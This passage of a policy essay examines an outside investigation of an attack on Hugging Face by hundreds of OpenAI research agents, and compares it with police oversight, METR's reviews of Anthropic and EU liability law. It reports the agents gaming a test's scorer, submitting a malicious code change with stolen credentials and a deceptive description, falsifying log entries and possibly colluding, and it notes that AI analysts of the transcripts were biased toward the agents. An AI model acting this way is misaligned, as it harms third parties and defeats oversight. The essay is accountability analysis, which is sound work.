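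The agreement also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards from the investigation. This is the most serious omission for anyone judging an enforcer, because the investigators could describe what 700 agents did but not assess why the safeguards had failed to stop them. METR and Redwood staff tested OpenAI's monitoring separately that summer, but they looked for weaknesses in the system and did not reconstruct how it had performed during the attack.

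OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, apart from the general scope and terms of the work. The investigators could say whether OpenAI had removed anything important to their conclusions, and they reported that it hadn't, except where noted. OpenAI also limited the published report to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, while the investigators' private report to the company had more than a hundred.

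The investigators began with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. They pointed out that such a search could miss agents that organised the attack without carrying it out, and OpenAI eventually supplied nearly every transcript from the message board's users, about 1,300 in total. To check the new set, the investigators drew 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity. Until the third visit, they had thought that a label in the messages referred to a stage of a project. The extra data showed that it was the name of an agent that was organising much of the work.

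Agents had falsified entries in at least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7 per cent. The falsifications the investigators found were small and obvious tests. More skilful ones would be harder to find, so the investigators could not rule out that they had missed some.

### AI analysts

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, tokens being the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. If they averaged three million tokens, one person reading 250 words a minute would need more than a century of full-time work to read them all. The investigators therefore had agents running GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading and pick out short passages for a person to check. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis.

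They made serious mistakes. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Wijk and colleagues expect that other errors remain, and think a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of them.

The analysts also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious code change to Hugging Face, with a description that made it look harmless. The analyst's summary did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. A second analyst then suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too worrying, because other agents on the message board had approved the change. Unlike random errors, this bias consistently makes the agents look better than they were.

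The investigators had no protection against an AI analyst that lied. Their analysts ran on the same model as about 5 per cent of the agents under investigation, and the investigators worried that reading about collusion might encourage an analyst to collude. They saw no analyst lie but were not confident that they would have noticed.

They did check the analysts' claims where they could. This can catch false statements but not omissions, because the checker only looks at what the analyst reported. To find omissions, people would have to read randomly chosen passages before seeing the analysis, list any serious misconduct, and then check whether the analysts had reported it. If the analysts had left out a fifth of the serious acts, a list of 30 would almost certainly reveal this, since the chance that all 30 had been reported would be about one in 800. Giving the same transcripts to a model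 from another developer would also help, though that model might share some of the bias.

Even so, the investigators needed AI analysts to do the work in the time they had. An operator that runs a million sessions a month would have the same problem after a serious failure, so it should test its AI analysts on staged cases beforehand.

### Whether the investigation set a good precedent

Wijk and colleagues call the exercise an "excellent precedent". OpenAI brought them in during its own investigation, gave them unredacted transcripts and made nine researchers available for questions. When they criticised its data in their drafts, OpenAI invited them back and supplied more and better data, although it could have made the company look worse.

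The outside investigators also changed the public account of the attack. The Decoder's earlier article described an attempt to steal the test's solutions, but the investigators found that the agents focused more on how to fool the scorer. Hiding the solutions better would do little to stop agents that already had a way to produce the answers and were trying to disguise how they had got them. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI published its own 37-page account on the same day as the outsiders' 91-page report, so readers could compare the two. The accounts were not fully independent, because OpenAI had drawn on the outsiders' work. The outsiders had not seen or checked OpenAI's account.

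The first argument against the terms is that they gave investigators less access than METR itself had asked for. According to The Decoder, METR had wanted investigators to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. It also wanted ablation tests, in which researchers retrain a model without part of its training data to see whether the behaviour goes away. At OpenAI, the investigators got interviews and nearly complete transcripts. They could not run the research model, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it and said that its own researchers could not use it either. Nobody outside OpenAI could therefore test whether the agents would have done something worse in slightly different circumstances, or find out what in their training had led to the attack.

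Heidy Khlaaf left OpenAI in 2021 and is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research non-profit. She argues that AI companies could give outsiders access to their systems, since outsiders already get access to nuclear and aircraft systems, whose makers also care about their intellectual property.

The investigators also depended on the company. In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues say they knew that a difficult investigation might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected some of their judgement calls during drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions. The admission is to their credit, but Gujarat's auditors were under the same pressure when factories could choose them. The free computing is a smaller problem, because the investigators used it all on the work and had none left to lose.

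The investigation set a good precedent for sharing evidence. The investigators' answers to the seven questions deserve a fair amount of trust, because they could object publicly to important redactions and had already shown that they would reject inadequate data. But the investigation set a poor precedent for deciding what to investigate, because OpenAI excluded questions about its safeguards, its training and its response, and its accountability depends mostly on those.

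### What civilian police boards can do

Many American cities have a civilian body that checks how the police handle complaints. *Civilian Oversight of Law Enforcement* (2016), by Joseph De Angelis, Richard Rosenthal and Brian Buchner, distinguishes bodies that investigate complaints themselves, bodies that review the police's own investigations, and auditors that look for patterns across many cases. Review bodies are cheap to run, but they see only the evidence that the police collected. De Angelis and colleagues found too little good research to say which type works best.

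William Terrill and Jason Ingram's *Citizen Complaints Against the Police* (2016) compared complaints in eight cities and found that they were upheld more often where civilians had a role in the decision. This suggests that outsiders judge some cases differently from police. It doesn't show that civilian involvement improved officers' behavior, and cities that involve civilians may differ from the others in many ways.

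A board can also have less power in practice than it has on paper. New York's Civilian Complaint Review Board investigates complaints itself and can issue subpoenas, which are legal orders to produce evidence. But the police commissioner makes the final decision on discipline. Eric Umansky and Mollie Simon also reported for ProPublica in 2020 that the department was withholding body camera footage and other records from the board's investigators. Newark, New Jersey, gave its board subpoena power, and the police union sued. The state's supreme court ruled in 2020 that the city couldn't grant this power without new state legislation, and that the board couldn't investigate an officer while the police were conducting their own investigation.

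OpenAI's outside investigators were in some ways better off than these boards, because the company cooperated. But they had no way to compel cooperation, and a less willing company could have refused. The comparison fits well because AI companies and police departments both have reasons to keep their evidence private.

### Investigations that follow a scandal

Since 1994, the US Justice Department has been able to investigate a whole police department for a "pattern or practice" of unlawful conduct, and some states can do the same. In *Policing the Police* (2020), the economists Tanaya Devi and Roland Fryer estimated how these investigations affected crime by comparing investigated cities with similar ones that weren't.

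Homicides and total crime fell on average after investigations that no widely publicised incident had preceded. But crime rose sharply after the five investigations that followed a "viral" incident in which someone died at the hands of the police, in Baltimore, Chicago, Cincinnati, Ferguson and Riverside. Devi and Fryer attribute almost 900 extra homicides and 34,000 extra serious crimes over two years to these five investigations. They think the most likely cause is that officers abruptly did less. In Chicago, contacts between police and civilians fell by almost 90 per cent in the month after the investigation was announced.

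It is hard to be sure the investigations caused the rise. In Baltimore, a riot, criminal charges against six officers and the announcement of the federal investigation all came within two weeks, so any of them could have led officers to hold back. In Chicago, a new rule requiring a longer form for every street stop took effect within a month of the announcement of that city's investigation. In *What Caused the 2016 Chicago Homicide Spike?* (2018), Paul Cassell and Richard Fowles blame the agreement behind that rule for the city's rise in homicides.

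Devi and Fryer reply that crime did not rise in the same way in cities that had a viral incident but no investigation, which is evidence against the incident alone being responsible. However, the government may have chosen to investigate the cities where relations between police and residents were worst, and five cases are too few to rule this out. The finding that ordinary investigations did no harm, and may have reduced crime, is based on more cities.

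The people who set an AI enforcer's threshold could react as Devi and Fryer think the officers did, even though the enforcer itself has no morale to lose. Suppose the marketplace wrongly removes a popular seller just before a holiday, the story spreads and a regulator opens an investigation. The enforcement team could most easily avoid another embarrassment by moving from the low threshold to the high one, but missed violations would then rise from 100 a month to 2,000. The investigator should therefore record the threshold and the estimated number of violations on the first day, and require the operator to report any change. Investigating regularly, rather than only after a scandal, would also put less pressure on the team to overreact.

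### METR's reviews of Anthropic

In October 2026, METR published a review of Anthropic's claim that its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was also that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. But they called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

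The reviewers relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could judge its argument but not inspect the systems it described. The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public one, and these led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or block its publication but did neither. The reviewers made minor changes in response to its comments.

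Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced much deeper access for METR that month, similar to an employee's. The company said evaluators should hold no equity in the firm they assess. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that six METR staff moved into Anthropic's offices and that the company cannot veto their conclusions. Anthropic can still require them to remove certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

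The first result came in November, in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers advance faster. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions, and it listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

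METR's evaluators therefore learned more in November than in October, but readers could check less of the evidence they relied on. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and outsiders cannot tell whether they would have read it differently. Deeper access makes investigators better informed, but the public then has to rely more on their judgement, so their independence matters more.

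### The powers an outside investigator needs

The obstacles in these cases suggest what an investigator should be able to do.

| Obstacle | Power that would remove it |
|---|---|
| OpenAI set the dates and agreed the questions | Decide the scope, and widen it if the evidence leads further |
| Nobody outside could run the main model | Order the company to keep a working copy, and test it in a secure setting |
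| OpenAI chose the first transcripts | Collect records directly from the company's systems |
| New York's police withheld footage | Compel evidence and interviews, with penalties for refusal |
| Anthropic redacted key evidence | Have someone outside the company rule on disputed redactions |
| Investigators feared discouraging future invitations | Investigate without an invitation, using public or pooled funds |
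| New York's commissioner can overrule the board | Require a public reply by a deadline, and refer the case to a regulator |

The power to preserve evidence is the most urgent. An operator whose enforcement model has wrongly removed thousands of sellers should replace it immediately, but must keep the old version so that investigators can rerun the cases. OpenAI had good reason to restrict access to a model that had attacked another company, so a preservation order should let a company take a model out of use as long as investigators can still test it under secure conditions.

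Air accident investigation shows how most of these powers can work together. The US National Transportation Safety Board decides for itself what to investigate after a crash and controls the evidence. The manufacturer can contribute its engineers' knowledge but doesn't control the report. The Board cannot punish anyone, but it makes recommendations that the transport department must answer within 90 days. American law also bars the Board's reports as evidence in damages lawsuits, so that companies and pilots have less reason to hide things from it. A marketplace investigator could follow the same model and leave courts to decide who pays, though both should have access to the underlying logs.

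These powers are too intrusive to use for every mistaken suspension. The marketplace's mandate could require an outside investigation if the enforcer wrongly removed more than 100 agents in a day, if a missed violation cost shoppers more than $1 million, or if anyone found a falsified entry in the enforcer's log. The people who approve the mandate should set these thresholds in advance, because an operator deciding during a crisis will tend to conclude that it doesn't warrant an investigation.

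### Dividing the responsibility

Hugging Face had only one company to pursue, since OpenAI had developed, run and monitored the agents. In the marketplace, four different firms may provide a seller's agent, its model, the enforcer and the marketplace, and each firm can blame the other three.

If the enforcer wrongly removes Harbour Kitchenware's agent, the operator should compensate the seller first, because the operator chose the enforcer, gave it the power to remove agents and holds the evidence. The seller may not even know which company built the enforcer. The operator can then recover a share from whoever contributed to the mistake. Suppose the enforcer's developer had promised a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent, but a faulty update raised the rate to 0.2 per cent. At the high threshold, that would add about 995 wrongful suspensions a month. If compensation were $1,000 per suspension,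 the developer would owe the operator about $995,000 for that month.

A violation that the enforcing system misses is different, because someone else committed it. If two sellers' agents collude, the sellers should repay the shoppers even if neither told its agent to collude, because otherwise they would keep the profit. A seller whose agent colluded despite clear instructions not to could then seek compensation from the developer of the agent's model, if the developer should have found the fault in testing.

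The penalties an operator pays for missed violations and for wrongful suspensions have to be set together. If it pays $3,000 for each missed violation and nothing for wrongful suspensions, the low threshold costs it $300,000 a month and the high one $6 million. It will choose the low one and suspend agents in nearly 50,000 compliant sessions. If it also has to pay $1,000 for each wrongful suspension, the low threshold costs about $50 million a month and the high one about $7 million, so it will choose the high one.

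It would be better to hold an operator to its published recall, the share of violations it says its enforcer catches, than to make it pay for every missed violation. Paying for every miss would make the operator insure the public against other people's misconduct, and it might prefer to run no enforcer at all. If it claimed 60 per cent recall and an audit measured 50, it would have missed 500 more violations a month than it promised, and would owe $1.5 million. Nobody could identify the extra 500, so the money should go into a fund for affected shoppers.

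| Party | Wrongful removal | Missed violation |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Compensates the seller, then recovers shares from others | Pays if it ignored a flag or fell short of its published recall or coverage |
| Deployer | Bears any loss it could easily have avoided by replying | Repays what its agent's violation cost others |
| Enforcer's developer | Repays the operator for errors beyond the promised rate | The same |
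| Policed agent's developer | Usually nothing, unless its agent falsely incriminated itself | Pays if a fault it should have found caused the violation |

This division works only if the investigator can tell the causes apart. The impossible tasks, the research model's training and the weak isolation between agents probably all contributed in the Hugging Face case, but the investigation could examine only the impossible tasks in any depth.

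### What EU law settles

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". Specific deadlines come from a voluntary code of practice that OpenAI has signed. Fortune (2026) gives the deadline as 15 days, or two for the most severe cases, in an article on another incident, in which OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki. The European Commission confirmed that it had received OpenAI's report on the wiki but would not say when, so the public could not tell whether the company had met the deadline.

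The Act also gives the Commission some of the powers METR lacked. Under Articles 91 and 92, it can demand documents, evaluate a model through direct access and appoint independent experts to do so. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models. But the Act generally does not cover research and testing before a model goes on the market. OpenAI said the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was never intended for production, so that model may fall outside these rules.

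Article 54 of the Digital Services Act lets users seek compensation for losses caused by a platform's breach of its duties under the Act. After a wrongful removal, a seller could use it if the operator gave no reasons or let software alone reject the seller's complaint. It is less help to a seller that received a full explanation and a proper hearing but still lost because of a mistake. That seller would have to rely on its contract and national law.

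The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes developers liable for defective software, including AI, without proof of fault. It applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. But only individuals can claim, and only for harm such as injury, damage to private property or lost personal data. The directive doesn't cover a seller's lost trade or a shopper's overpayment. The Commission had proposed a separate directive to make it easier to prove fault in cases involving AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

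Shoppers who overpaid can sue the sellers under EU competition law if the sellers broke it. They probably have no claim if the agents merely followed each other's prices, which the law doesn't forbid. The operator is in a safer position because the Digital Services Act protects a platform from liability for illegal content it doesn't know about, and under Article 7 it doesn't lose that protection by voluntarily looking for such content. The operator's defence would be much weaker if its staff had read a flag and ignored it.

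The contract between the marketplace operator and the enforcer's developer, not any of these laws, determines how they divide the cost of a wrongful removal. A developer with more bargaining power can write the contract to exclude nearly all of its own liability.
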